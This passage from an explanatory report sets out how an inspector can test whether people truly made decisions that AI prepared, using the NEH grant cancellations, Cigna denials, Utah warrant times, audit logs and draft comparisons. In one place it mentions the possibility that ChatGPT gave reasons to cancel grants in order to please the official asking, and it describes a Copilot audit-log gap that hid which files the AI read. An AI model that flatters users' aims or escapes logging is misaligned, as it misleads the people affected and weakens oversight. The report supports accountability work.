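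On 1 April McDonald emailed Fox and asked him to spare any project whose rationale made clear that it had no DEI component. He added that "it's your decision on whether to discontinue funding any of the projects". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation.

Fox sent the notices between 1 and 3 April from an email account outside the agency's system. DOGE staff had drafted them, and McDonald testified that he had not typed the "/s/ Michael McDonald" that served as his signature. He had only allowed them to use his name. The version that McMahon reproduces refers to the President's agenda and to an order about shrinking the bureaucracy. It doesn't mention DEI or the grantee's project. A grantee who received it could not have known that a rationale existed or that ChatGPT had written it.

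DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived, many of them for archival projects such as the papers of George Washington and Einstein.

### Why the Chairman did not decide

McDonald's email is probably the best single piece of evidence in the case. He wrote it before anybody had sued, to the people whose power it described, and it was an awkward admission for the head of an agency. It fits with a message from the day before, in which Fox did not seem to think he needed McDonald's approval. Fox wrote that he and Cavanaugh would carry out the terminations by the end of the week, and that they would prefer McDonald to stay on their side, but that he should let them know if he was "no longer interested".

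Other officials understood the situation the same way. NEH's chief information officer told a grantee that DOGE had cancelled the award and that NEH staff like him hadn't realised it was happening. The director of NEH's research division wrote that terminating some fellowships was "not an agency decision".

In January 2026 McDonald testified that he had been "the final decider". McMahon rejected this without a trial, which a US judge may do only when there is no genuine dispute about the facts that matter. She held that the documents, including emails, contradicted his testimony so clearly that it could not create such a dispute. The usual reason to prefer messages from the time is that their writers did not yet know what they would later need to prove.

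Such messages can still be false. Fox also told McDonald that he was "getting pressure from the top". Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had applied no pressure and that the line was a tactic to hurry McDonald. Here the testimony was more reliable than the message. But the bluff doesn't weaken the message as evidence of who was in charge, since Fox plainly expected to go ahead with or without McDonald. An inspector can rely on messages to learn who gave way to whom, while checking separately whether what people told each other was true.

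The judge also relied on McDonald's inability to explain the choices. He could not say how DOGE had distinguished the grants it kept from the ones it cancelled, and he did not know why it had kept a grant to add 200 entries about the Revolutionary era to an encyclopedia of Virginia. She concluded that someone who cannot explain such choices does not exercise meaningful authority over them. This inference is weaker than she makes it sound, because nearly ten months had passed and few officials could account for particular lines in a list of 1,400.

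His disagreement with the choices is better evidence. He testified that the Colfax grant did not involve DEI, and that a grant for Holocaust education, which DOGE had added to the list, was neither DEI nor wasteful. Anyone can forget the reason for a decision, but it is much harder to explain why he would have cancelled grants he thought should continue if he had been free to choose.

Unlike the council manager who approves a refusal in thirteen seconds, McDonald looked at the rationales, formed a view and argued for it, but he lacked the power to put it into effect. An inspector who searched only for signs of attention, such as opened files or written comments, would have found some and might have concluded that McDonald made the decision. An inspector should therefore also find out what happened when the person who signed disagreed with the people or software that had prepared the decision.

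The judge treats the decision to spare some grants as DOGE's too, and Fox sent round the final lists of grants to cancel and to keep. But ACLS describes what appears to be the same "keep" list as the work of McDonald and his colleague Adam Wolfson, who were recommending grants to save. If so, the two men may have had real influence over which 40 or so grants survived, though that would not change who decided about the other 1,400.

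### Whether anyone reviewed ChatGPT's answers

Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step", which implies that a person did something with them afterwards. To determine whether he and Cavanaugh had exercised any judgement over the answers, McMahon looked for a single case in which Fox had read a rationale, disagreed with it and kept the grant. Neither Fox nor the government's lawyers had named one, and she concluded that DOGE had adopted the rationales wholesale.

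The lack of examples is stronger evidence here than in many cases, where examples may exist that nobody has looked for. The government had access to the people and the files, and it had every reason to look. Fox also had hundreds of opportunities to disagree.

Many of ChatGPT's answers were plainly bad, so if a reviewer never rejected one, it wasn't because they were all good. ChatGPT linked a whaling museum to DEI because the museum wanted to offer visitors an "inclusive" experience. It also linked DEI to the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, because this celebrated Dutch colonial culture, and to a set of old Boston Pops concert recordings. It flagged a course in medical humanities at Georgetown University because the course would improve the well-being of students preparing for careers in health. Anybody who read these rationales with an open mind would have rejected some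 of them, so they tested the reviewer much as deliberately planted errors would.

Fox may still have read the bad rationales and not cared, because he wanted to cancel the grants anyway. When lawyers asked him about the Colfax documentary, he defended ChatGPT's answer and said the film was "focused on a singular race". This shows that he agreed with the answer in January 2026, but it is poor evidence that he had thought about it the previous spring.

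Cavanaugh testified that the two staff members read each grant's description in the spreadsheet, along with its size and whether any money was left. They didn't open the applications or look at the projects' websites. For the grants they picked out themselves, such as the "Craziest Grants", the staff made a real choice, though with very little information. There is no similar evidence that they weighed ChatGPT's answers.

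McMahon also suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them to please him. This is possible, but nobody tested it, and the words "relate at all" might alone explain many of the odd answers. An inspector could give the same version of the model the same descriptions with a more neutral question. If it answered "Yes" far less often, the wording of the original prompt caused much of the result.

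### Did ChatGPT cancel the grants?

McMahon attributed the decision to cancel the grants to DOGE's staff, because DOGE had selected ChatGPT, written the question and adopted the answers. She called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". The government's lawyers had argued that any viewpoint discrimination would have been ChatGPT's doing, an argument McMahon compared to a comedian's catchphrase, "The devil made me do it." Even ACLS, which had good reason to stress the role of AI, claims only that ChatGPT helped to "inform decisions".

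The judge's ruling on this point is about responsibility. An organisation can be fully responsible for a decision it left to a machine, so the ruling does not settle whether ChatGPT's answers determined the outcomes. To find that out, an inspector has to ask whether a different answer from ChatGPT would have saved a grant.

Several facts suggest that it usually would not have. Cavanaugh had listed 1,295 Biden-era grants on the day he met the agency's leaders. McDonald testified that the aim was to start again with "a clean slate" as far as possible. Wolfson said that Fox and Cavanaugh made it clear they wanted to end any grant that did not fit the new administration's priorities, whether or not it involved DEI. If the staff had already decided to end nearly everything, ChatGPT was mostly supplying reasons for that decision.

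The "No" answers are the best test of this, because they show what happened when ChatGPT gave no reason to cancel. McMahon writes that ChatGPT answered "No" for a project in which veterans and other people in West Texas would discuss literature about war, and "Yes" for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans. She says only the Chinese American project was marked for termination, which suggests the answer made a difference. But she doesn't say how many "No" answers there were or what happened to those grants as a group.

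Her other figures suggest that a "No" gave little protection. She counts 1,057 grants that DOGE identified as DEI and cancelled for that reason, about 420 fewer than the 1,477 on the cancellation lists. She also certified a separate group of plaintiffs whose grants DOGE had ended without marking them as DEI. McDonald's email also seems to support this, because it implies that some listed projects had rationales showing no link to DEI. But he later explained that he had been worried about rationales too thin to establish a link, so he may have been complaining about bad "Yes" answers.

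These figures allow a rough estimate of how many grants DOGE cancelled despite a "No" from ChatGPT. It assumes that every "Yes" led to one of the 1,057 DEI cancellations, and that DOGE either cancelled or deliberately spared every grant that ChatGPT assessed. Either assumption could be wrong. If both hold, at least 105 of ChatGPT's 1,162 answers were "No". Only about 40 grants survived, so at least 65 of the grants with a "No", or 62%, were cancelled anyway. If all of the roughly 420 grants without a DEI mark had received a "No", the share would be over 90%. An inspector with Fox's spreadsheet and the final lists could get an exact count by matching grant numbers, and she should do so before drawing any conclusion about ChatGPT's influence.

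The judgment supports two accounts of why the grants were cancelled. In one passage, McMahon writes that the 1,057 grants were terminated because of the DEI label alone. In another, she writes that all the grants at issue appear to have been chosen because they dated from the Biden years. She didn't have to choose between these accounts because she found both grounds unconstitutional, but an inspector would have to. If the label was decisive, ChatGPT in effect decided the cases that it alone had flagged. If the date was decisive, people had made the decision before they opened ChatGPT, and it only wrote the reasons.

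The second account seems closer to the truth for most of the grants. Even so, a person may not have decided each case in the way an agreement to limit delegation might require. "Cancel every open grant awarded since January 2021" would count as a rule people set in advance. But the staff made exceptions, so they were also choosing between grants, and there is no sign that anyone with the power to spare the Colfax documentary considered it. If the agreement required a person to consider every case, an inspector should record a breach for that grant, even though she cannot say that ChatGPT decided it.

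### What the official record left out

The plaintiffs did not have most of this evidence at the start. In 2025, before they obtained any internal documents, McMahon held that they had not shown they were likely to win on the claim that DOGE had acted without authority. The government then gave the court 27 documents, all from NEH, as the complete administrative record, meaning everything the agency's decision-makers had considered. None explained how the grants were selected or who applied the criteria, and none mentioned keyword searches or AI.

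In December 2025 she ruled that the record was incomplete and ordered the government to add to it. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents and a log of those it withheld as legally privileged. The new documents revealed the keyword lists, the use of ChatGPT and the role of people outside the agency. On the fuller record, the judge who had been unpersuaded a year earlier found no serious doubt about who had been in charge.

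The first record covered the agency's own work but had nothing on the most important step, the selection of grants. When a file is otherwise in order but lacks that step, a reader can reasonably suspect that the selection took place elsewhere and ask who else was involved. The gap is not evidence of AI in particular, because an unrecorded conversation or careless filing would produce the same gap. The judge sharply criticised the government for claiming that the record was complete, but she based her findings about who had made the decision on documents that arrived later.

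Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald had all used Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically, and the plaintiffs asked for sanctions over the lost messages. Under US federal rules, a court may presume that lost messages were unfavourable to the party that lost them only if that party meant to keep them from the other side, and even gross negligence is not enough. McMahon found no proof of such intent, and no harm to the plaintiffs because they had won without the messages.

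An inspector with less other evidence could be unable to go further, because an organisation could let its most revealing messages disappear and face no penalty unless someone proved its motive. An agreement could avoid this problem by requiring the parties to keep all messages about the decisions it covers, and by stating in advance what an inspector may conclude if messages are missing.

### Which records to request

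An inspector should send her requests to everyone who took part in the decision, including contractors and other agencies, because the organisation named on the notice may hold very few of the records. The NEH case suggests asking for the following.

| Record | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Selection criteria, search terms and early target lists, with their dates | Whether people had chosen the cases before the AI assessed them |
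| Every prompt, the text submitted with it, and the version of the model | How much the AI had to go on, and whether the wording invited a particular answer |
| All of the AI's answers, including those that nobody acted on | Whether outcomes changed when the answer changed |
| Every saved version of the working files, with authors and times | Who moved the AI's text into the official file, and whether anyone altered it |
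| Messages between the people who prepared the decision and the person who signed it, including those on private phones and chat apps | Who prevailed when they disagreed |
| Final lists of the cases acted on and the cases spared | Whether any consistent rule separates the two |
| The notice as sent, with its drafts, the sending account and the source of the signature | Whether the person named on it had any part in issuing it |
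| Explanations that staff gave to outsiders at the time | Who people inside the organisation believed had decided |
| A list of records withheld, deleted or lost | Where the remaining gaps are, and who was responsible for them |

An organisation has little reason to keep AI answers that nobody acted on, so they are easy to overlook. Without them, an inspector sees only cases where the AI's answer matched the outcome, and cannot tell whether the answer affected it.

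She should also interview the people involved as soon as possible after reading the documents. In January 2026 the plaintiffs' lawyers questioned Cavanaugh, Fox, Wolfson and McDonald under oath within eight days of one another. Two of their questions would be useful in almost any inspection. She can ask the person who signed why similar cases had different outcomes, and ask whoever ran the AI to name an answer he rejected. If he names one, the saved outputs and the final lists should show whether he is right.

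## Approval times

In the humanities grants case, emails and testimony showed who had chosen the grants. An office that approves hundreds of cases a day rarely has emails about any one of them, but its software usually records when an approver opened a case and when she approved it. If the gap was too short for anybody to read the material, she did not read it in that session, but an inspector can infer much less from a long gap.

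### Minimum reading time

The *minimum reading time* is the shortest time in which a person could have read the material a decision depends on. To estimate it, the inspector divides the word count by a reading speed. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults read English non-fiction silently at an average of 238 words a minute. At that speed, a 4,800-word file takes about 20 minutes. An approver who spends 45 seconds on it has time to read about 180 words, less than 4% of the file.

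If the software records only approvals, the inspector can divide the length of the working day by the number of cases approved. Someone who approves 400 cases in seven hours has an average of 63 seconds for each, enough to read about 250 words. This average is harder to explain away than a short gap between two approvals. A reviewer might read forty files before lunch and then approve them all within a minute, but the daily average would still include the time she spent reading.

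Because 238 is an average, many people read faster. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute, according to Education Progress, which puts the limit under ideal laboratory conditions at about 800. Brysbaert found no evidence that readers can switch to a faster way of reading, except by scanning a text for particular items, but experienced officials do scan. An inspector who plans to accuse an approver should therefore repeat the calculation at a speed that favours the approver. At 650 words a minute, 4,800 words still take more than seven minutes, and an approver could read only about a tenth of the file in 45 seconds. If the approver had taken ten minutes, that would be enough time to read the file at 650 words a minute but not at 238, so the time alone would not prove whether the approver had read it.

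Deciding which words to count is harder. The test proposed earlier for an agreement does not require an approver to read every page, so counting the whole file would set the minimum time too high. Suppose the hardship file is mostly standard wording, and the tenant's explanation and the doctor's letter come to 600 words. The manager could read those in two and a half minutes at the average speed, or in 55 seconds at 650 words a minute. The inspector can calculate one minimum time for the whole file and another for the least the manager had to read to be able to reject the recommendation, including some evidence that did not come from the AI. An approval time between the two shows only that she left some pages unread, while a time below the lower minimum shows that she lacked the information to decide, unless she got it some other way. Word counts mean little for bank statements, photographs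 and scans, so the inspector could instead time a few experienced colleagues reviewing the same documents.

### Lawyers who sign without reading

The US Fair Debt Collection Practices Act forbids debt collectors from falsely implying that a letter or lawsuit comes from a lawyer. Courts have generally taken a lawyer's signature to mean that the lawyer gave the individual debtor's case some professional thought, so they have had to decide how much review is enough.

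In *Clomon v. Jackson* (1993), a federal appeals court in New York ruled against a lawyer whose printed signature appeared on about a million collection letters a year. He had approved the wording and the general procedure but did not look at individual debtors' files. Even working full time, he would have had about seven seconds per letter, so it was clear without a log of his working day that he had not reviewed each file.

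A log did matter in *Bock v. Pressler & Pressler* (2014). The law firm's software assembled lawsuits from creditors' data, staff who were not lawyers checked them, and a lawyer approved them on screen. The firm's records showed that he spent about four seconds on the lawsuit against Bock, enough time to read 16 words at average speed. It was one of several hundred he handled that day. A federal judge in New Jersey held that the lawyer's signature falsely implied a meaningful review by a lawyer. An appeals court set the ruling aside in 2016, but only because the judge had not considered whether Bock had suffered the kind of harm needed to sue in federal court. In 2017 the judge found that Bock had.

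Collectors have also won such cases. In *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Weltman, Weinberg & Reis* (2018), a US regulator sued an Ohio law firm whose computer system sent out demand letters on the firm's letterhead without a lawyer looking at each account first. An advisory jury found that the regulator had not proved that lawyers weren't meaningfully involved, and the judge ruled for the firm. He gave weight to the lawyers' work on the firm's procedures and to their part in the process before and after the letters were sent.

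The ICO does not count setting up a recruitment tool as human involvement in a decision if people then leave the tool to reject candidates. If such work on procedures did count, the time a lawyer spent on one debtor would hardly matter, and the log in *Bock* would have been irrelevant.

### Cigna's bulk denials

In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna, a large American health insurer, had a system that let its doctors reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. According to company documents, the doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, published by Becker's, quotes a former Cigna doctor who said "We literally click and submit" and estimated that 50 claims took ten seconds.

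As the doctor's account suggests, the 1.2-second average doesn't show how long anyone looked at a particular claim, because doctors denied claims in batches and the average divides the time for each batch among its claims. A doctor could in principle have spent a minute checking why the system had grouped fifty claims together, then denied them all for a good reason. The more damaging allegation, that nobody opened the files, doesn't depend on the average.

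Cigna disputes what the figure implies. *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025) quotes a statement in which the company said that the process, called PxDx (for "procedure to diagnosis"), applies only after patients have had their treatment, that most of them pay nothing extra if Cigna denies the claim, and that neither AI nor an algorithm powers it. Courts may not accept that PxDx uses no algorithm, since software that compares treatments with a list of diagnoses is an algorithm in the ordinary sense. But Cigna may well be right that it isn't AI. If people wrote the list and a clerk could apply it by hand, the software follows a rule that people set in advance. The 1.2 seconds would then show that the doctors did not review the claims, but not that an AI decided them.

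Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Cigna argued that three of them had no standing to challenge PxDx, because it sends a separate letter whenever it denies a claim through that process and its records contained no such letters for these three. The three patients offered no evidence against this. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California accepted that PxDx had not handled their claims and dismissed their complaints about it. Even an accurate average time for a process may not apply to a particular person's case, so an inspector needs a record that the process handled that case before she uses the average.

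In the same order, Judge Dale Drozd ruled against Cigna on a point that matters more for nominal sign-off. The patients' insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors met this requirement because they controlled PxDx. Drozd rejected a reading that would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", Hilton reports. He was ruling on whether the patients had a case to argue, so he had to take most of their allegations as true. But he dismissed their claims for the unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money, according to Courthouse News.

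In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that its decisions on the patients' claims broke federal benefits law. By August 2026 it had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The parties proposed to argue between October 2026 and March 2027 about whether the two remaining named patients can represent everyone affected. The court had earlier set a trial for November 2027, so the 1.2-second figure has not yet been tested at trial.

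Cigna also set target times for requests that its doctors reviewed one at a time. In early 2022, its internal dashboards showed targets of four minutes for a request to approve treatment in advance and two to five minutes for most drug requests, according to a later ProPublica report republished by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance. Debby Day, a former Cigna medical director, recalled colleagues telling her they could not do the work properly in four minutes. An inspector should ask for such targets early on. If the target is shorter than the minimum time needed to read a typical file, then regardless of what the training manual says, the organisation has not given its approvers the capacity to decide.

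### Laws that require individual review

Some American states now require a doctor to review each denial. Arizona's House Bill 2175, passed in 2025 and in force since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to individually review any denial of a claim or request for advance approval on grounds of medical necessity. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on recommendations from another source. The California law that the Cigna patients cite allows only licensed health professionals who are competent in the clinical issues involved to deny care on those grounds. Senate Bill 1120, an amendment in force since January 2025, adds that an AI tool may not itself do so.

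Neither law sets a minimum time. A fixed minimum would be too long for simple cases and too short for difficult ones, and approvers could meet it by leaving a case open while they did something else, although it would be easy to enforce and would catch anyone denying claims in batches of fifty. It would probably be better for an agreement to require organisations to keep the approval times and the documents. An inspector could then work out a minimum for each file, which the approver would not know in advance.

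### Search warrants in Utah

Much better data on review times comes from judges. Police in Utah apply for search warrants through an electronic system, and a judge must check that the facts justify a search. The system records, to the second, when the judge first opens an application and when she decides it. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) analysed about 33,500 applications from March 2017 to January 2020. The median review took 3 minutes and 3 seconds. The median approval took 2 minutes and 50 seconds, and a tenth of approvals took 57 seconds or less. Half of the approved applications were longer than 979 words, which takes just over four minutes to read at 238 words a minute.

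Approvals this fast also occur outside software. Researchers who observed 84 warrant proceedings for a 1985 study found that the median proceeding took 2 minutes and 12 seconds.

When de Figueiredo and colleagues showed their early results to judges and lawyers, many replied that honest review is often fast. Applications to test a suspected drunk driver's blood are nearly all alike. Police who investigate a group may submit almost the same application for each suspect, and a judge who has sent an application back need only check the correction. The researchers tested these explanations by removing such cases.

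| Approvals included | Median review time |
|---|---|
| All | 2:50 |
| Without drunk-driving cases | 3:11 |
| Without applications that closely resembled another | 2:38 |
| First submissions only | 2:53 |

None of the explanations accounts for much of the speed. A better defence is that judges skip the standard wording and the officer's account of his own qualifications. The study used a language model to pick out the facts and found a median of 465 words, which takes about two minutes to read at average speed. A judge who read only the facts of a typical application could have finished within the median approval time, with almost a minute left to think, so the median alone does not show careless review.

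The quickest approvals are harder to defend. Someone reading at 238 words a minute can read about 226 words in 57 seconds, but three-quarters of the applications had more than 292 words of facts. The study also compared the time for each approved application with its length, which is better evidence than any average. Even at 650 words a minute, a substantial share of approvals were too quick for the judge to have read the whole application, and many were too quick for the judge to have read just the facts.

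The Utah Judiciary, the judges' own organisation, rejects the findings. It says that it pointed out inaccuracies in the data almost a year before publication and that the researchers did not correct them, according to KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026). The Judiciary's quoted statement does not specify the errors. The Judiciary also says that, according to its own data, judges spend an average of about 12 minutes on each warrant.

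Twelve minutes and three minutes could both be correct, because one is a mean and the other a median. The study's mean was 22 minutes and 45 seconds, but it fell to about nine minutes when the researchers removed 17 of the more than 33,000 reviews, each of which lasted over 60 hours. The longest lasted 126 days, presumably because a judge opened the warrant application and forgot it. An organisation that wants to look diligent can truthfully quote the mean, so an inspector should ask for the individual times.

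Measured approval times also depend on the starting point. In an earlier newspaper count of about 8,400 Utah warrants, quoted in Techdirt's *Disrupting The Fourth Amendment* (2018), two dozen (0.3%) were approved in under a minute. That count seems to start from the officer's request, so it includes the time before the judge looked at the warrant. De Figueiredo and colleagues measure from when the judge opened the warrant, and find that about a tenth took under a minute.

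Some judges had also reported that the software disconnected them during reviews. If the clock restarted when they logged back in, the recorded times would be too short. The researchers found no sign of this but said their copy of the data probably would not show it. An inspector with access to the system can check this by opening a test case, disconnecting, logging back in and approving the case.

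### What short and long times can prove

A short approval time is good evidence that the approver did not read the material on the screen between opening the case and approving it. To conclude that she never read it, an inspector also has to rule out that she reviewed the case at another time. For example, a council manager who approved a hardship case in thirteen seconds might have read a printed copy of the file on the train, spent half an hour on the phone with the tenant the day before, or heard a colleague present the case at a meeting. The approval would then only record a decision she had already made.

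These explanations are common enough that an inspector should ask about them before she accuses anyone. Most leave traces, such as a calendar entry, a printer log or an earlier visit to the same case. They also become less believable as the number of cases rises. A manager may have discussed one case at length, but she is unlikely to have discussed 400 in a day. If she says she always reads on paper, the inspector can ask how many pages her office printed that month.

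When a manager approves a batch of fifty cases with one click, dividing the time by fifty doesn't show how long she spent on each case. The inspector should first find out what the cases have in common. The manager may have considered all of them in a few minutes if she read one application carefully and the other 49 ask for the same winter heating payment on the same facts. But if the only thing they share is that the AI recommended refusal, she didn't consider any of them individually.

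Long approval times are weak evidence that a person made the decision. As the 126-day warrant review shows, a case can stay open while nobody looks at it. Some software closes idle cases or records scrolling and typing, which helps, but an approver who knows this can scroll without reading. Even if she reads every word, she might do so only because the rules require it, having already decided to approve whatever the AI recommended. At most, a long time shows that she had the opportunity to decide. Other records, such as which documents she opened, are needed to show how she used it.

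### Whether time rises with length and difficulty

An average approval time hides the most useful pattern, which is whether a manager spent longer on longer files. Suppose two managers each review the same four files, of 240, 600, 1,100 and 1,900 words, and each average four minutes a file. The first spends about four minutes on every file. The second spends one minute on the shortest, then two and a half, four and a half, and eight on the longest, which is roughly how long it would take to read them. The first manager's times are unrelated to what was in the files, and he cannot have read all of the longest one at an ordinary speed.

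De Figueiredo and colleagues looked for this pattern in Utah. They found a correlation of 0.069 between the length of an approved application and the time the judge took, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that time rises in exact step with length. The correlation was no higher when they counted only the facts. They conclude that length made no meaningful difference on average, although its effect was statistically detectable once they allowed for other factors.

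But their figures for different types of crime suggest a closer connection. The last column divides the median length by the median time. The table leaves out applications that involved several types of crime, and drug cases, of which there were only 31.

| Type of crime | Median words | Median approval time | Words per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle | 659 | 1:58 | 335 |
| Property | 1,149 | 3:22 | 341 |
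| Violent | 1,190 | 3:17 | 362 |
| Vice and morals | 1,416 | 3:49 | 371 |
| Other | 1,403 | 3:25 | 411 |

Judges took nearly twice as long on types of application that were about twice as long. The correlation may be so low partly because forgotten cases obscure the relationship. Even after the researchers removed the most extreme times, the data included one approval that supposedly took 43 hours, and this kind of correlation is very sensitive to such values. The judges may also have been adjusting to the type of crime rather than the individual application, since the researchers saw little sign that longer applications took longer within each type. An inspector can reduce the effect of extreme times by grouping files of similar length and comparing the groups' median times, within one type of case if there are enough files.

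She should also do this separately for each approver. In one Utah district, the slowest judges typically took nine or ten times as long as the fastest, and a few judges in the state had medians of around a minute. A statewide median of three minutes would misrepresent both groups. Differences this large do not show which judges were right, but they make it unlikely that all of them were working at the speed the job required.

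Extra time spent on difficult files is better evidence of human review than extra time spent on long ones, because software can force an approver to scroll through a long file but cannot easily make her slow down at a contradiction. In Utah, the median denial took 6 minutes and 54 seconds, more than twice as long as the median approval. This suggests that some judges stopped when something looked wrong. However, a judge who denies an application must also give a reason, and typing it may account for part of the extra time.

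An inspector can avoid that complication by looking only at cases where the approver accepted the AI's recommendation. The inspector can then compare hardship files in which a document contradicts the AI's summary, such as a letter from the tenant's sister that describes the £9,000 as a loan, with files of about the same length that contain no contradiction. If the manager regularly spends longer on the files with a contradiction, she probably noticed the contradictions and thought about them. If her times are the same for both groups, she may have settled each contradiction at a glance, but more likely she never saw them.

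## Documents opened and drafts changed

An approval time shows how long the hardship case was on the manager's screen, but not whether she looked at the bank statements or the doctor's letter. Office software often logs which files people open and saves earlier drafts of letters. An inspector can use these records to find out which files the manager opened and what she changed in a letter. The records have gaps, and AI assistants have added some new ones.

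### What office software records

Microsoft 365, which many organisations use for email, documents and an AI assistant, keeps a central audit log of what each account does, but an entry in the log usually proves less than its name suggests.

| Entry | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| File opened | Her account opened the file at that time | Whether she read it, and how much of it |
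| File previewed | The software displayed the file, or part of it | Whether she looked at more than the first page |
| File downloaded | A copy went to her computer | Whether she ever opened the copy |
| Mail item accessed | Her mail program or account retrieved the message | Whether she read it or opened the attachment |
| AI assistant query | She asked the assistant something, and it drew on certain files | What she asked, and whether she read the answer |

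The mail entry is the easiest to misread, because its purpose is to help investigate break-ins. Microsoft says the system logs an attacker's access to a message even when there is no sign that anyone read it. Some entries come from synchronisation, in which a desktop mail program copies a whole folder to the computer. Aon, a consultancy that investigates break-ins, advises assuming that the attacker has every message in the folder. That is a sensible way to judge what an attacker might have seen, but a synchronisation entry does not show that a manager read everything her laptop copied.

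Mail entries can also be missing. If a mailbox generates more than 1,000 entries in less than 24 hours, the system stops logging mail access there for the next 24 hours, according to Microsoft's *Investigate compromised email accounts using Purview Audit (Premium)*. Petri's *Interpreting the Office 365 MailItemsAccessed Audit Event* reports that Microsoft has said this affects fewer than 1% of mailboxes. But a shared mailbox that a whole office uses to handle claims is more likely than most to reach the limit, so an inspector should check whether it did before concluding that nobody opened anything that day.

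A log can record an action as approved when no person approved it. Microsoft 365, for example, can ask a reviewer whether to destroy an old document. Microsoft's *Audit log activities* lists the same event, "Approved disposal", whether the reviewer approved or the system approved automatically because nobody acted within a set period.

The standard log is kept for 180 days and the premium version for a year, or up to ten years, according to Texas A&M, a university that uses the system. If a tenant challenges a refusal after seven months, the record of what the manager opened may therefore be gone. An agreement that limits delegation would need to require a longer retention period.

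As with a short approval time, a missing entry may have an innocent explanation, because the manager may have read the material elsewhere, such as in a printout or a forwarded copy saved under another name. In a single case, a missing entry is good evidence that she did not open the file from her own account, but weaker evidence that she never saw the material.

Comparing groups of cases largely avoids this problem. Suppose the log shows that the manager in the ICO's recruitment example opened the answers of 19 of the 20 candidates the tool marked green, but only 7 of the 140 it marked red. Printouts and forwarded copies could explain some missing entries, but they should be about as common for green candidates as for red ones. Such a large difference most likely means that the tool's colours determined whom she considered.

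### Reading an AI summary instead of the file

If the manager asks Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, to summarise the bank statements, the log records a Copilot query and not a file she opened. Zack Korman, who works for the security company Pistachio, considers this correct, because she saw the file only through Copilot. The separate entry also lets an inspector tell whether the manager opened the statements, Copilot opened them for her, or neither did. An inspector who searches only for opened files cannot tell the last two cases apart.

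According to Microsoft, the Copilot entry lists the user, the time and the files Copilot used. It identifies each question and answer by a number but doesn't include the text, which an inspector has to request through a separate search tool. For AI products from other companies, the organisation must switch on paid logging, which keeps entries for 180 days. If the manager photographs the statements and gives them to a chatbot on her own phone, her employer's log won't record it.

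The log has also failed to record what Copilot read. In July 2025 Korman found that if he asked Copilot to summarize a file without linking to it, the log did not show that Copilot had used the file. He found this by accident while testing his company's product, and he says another researcher had told Microsoft about it a year earlier. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* reports that Microsoft told him a full fix would arrive on 17 August 2025 and that it did not plan to inform customers. Pistachio sells security products, so it benefits from the publicity, but Microsoft's decision to fix the problem suggests the problem was real.

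Korman describes the log as empty, but Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes an entry that lacked the file's name. If the second account is right, an inspector with records from before the fix can look for Copilot queries logged without a file name shortly before an approval. She still could not tell which file Copilot had summarised, but she would know to ask about it.

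Suppose the log is complete and shows that the manager had Copilot summarise the whole application, spent two minutes on the case, and approved the refusal without opening a document. On the ordinary consideration test, she may well have made the decision, because she knew what the case was about. A minister who reads a civil servant's summary instead of the papers behind it is still considered to have made the decision.

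She would fail the stricter test proposed earlier for an agreement, which requires some evidence from a source other than the AI. The minister passes because a civil servant who leaves something out of a summary has judged that it did not matter. If Copilot leaves out the sister's letter about the loan, no person has made that judgement.

Copilot is not the system that recommended the refusal, so its summary might expose a mistake in the recommendation. A manager who notices that the two conflict and works out which is right has done some of the deciding herself. If they match, she has learned only that two AI systems produced the same result, possibly by making the same mistake.

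The text of her questions can help show what she was doing. She might type "Summarise this in three lines" whether or not she meant to think about the answer. Asking "Did he explain where the £9,000 came from?" suggests that she had noticed the fact the refusal depended on. If she then opened the statement showing the payment, the inspector has much better evidence than a long approval time.

### Comparing the AI's draft with the signed version

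When the AI also writes the letter, an inspector can compare its first draft with the version the manager signed. The simplest measure is the share of words that changed, but it can be badly misleading. In a 400-word refusal letter, a manager might change 60 words, or 15%, by softening the greeting and rewriting the paragraph about appeals, without affecting the outcome. Replacing "refused" with "awarded" would reverse the outcome but change only one word, or 0.25%.

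A more useful check is whether any edit changed the outcome, the amount, a condition, or a fact they depend on. If the AI's draft calls the £9,000 savings, and the signed letter calls it a loan but refuses the grant for another reason, somebody looked into the money. A softer greeting shows at most that somebody read the greeting. The manager could also have pasted the draft into another AI tool and asked for a friendlier tone, in which case she didn't make the edits herself.

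An unedited letter is weak evidence that a manager signed off without reading it if the drafts are usually good. Suppose nine in ten drafts need no correction. A manager who reads every draft and fixes every faulty one would leave 90% unchanged, and one who reads nothing would leave 100% unchanged, so a single unedited letter barely distinguishes them. Fifty in a row would be stronger evidence, because a careful manager would have only about a 0.5% chance of receiving fifty sound drafts in a row.

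That figure depends heavily on how good the drafts are. If 99 in 100 need no correction, the chance of fifty sound drafts in a row is about 60%, so fifty unedited letters in a row would be unremarkable. The inspector can estimate the quality of the drafts by having experienced staff check a sample against the files. The calculation also assumes that faults occur independently, but one bad template may put the same fault in a whole week's letters.

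A draft may also need no changes because the manager decided first and told the AI what to say. Her contribution would then be in her instructions, so the inspector needs those as well as the draft.

### Police reports written with Draft One

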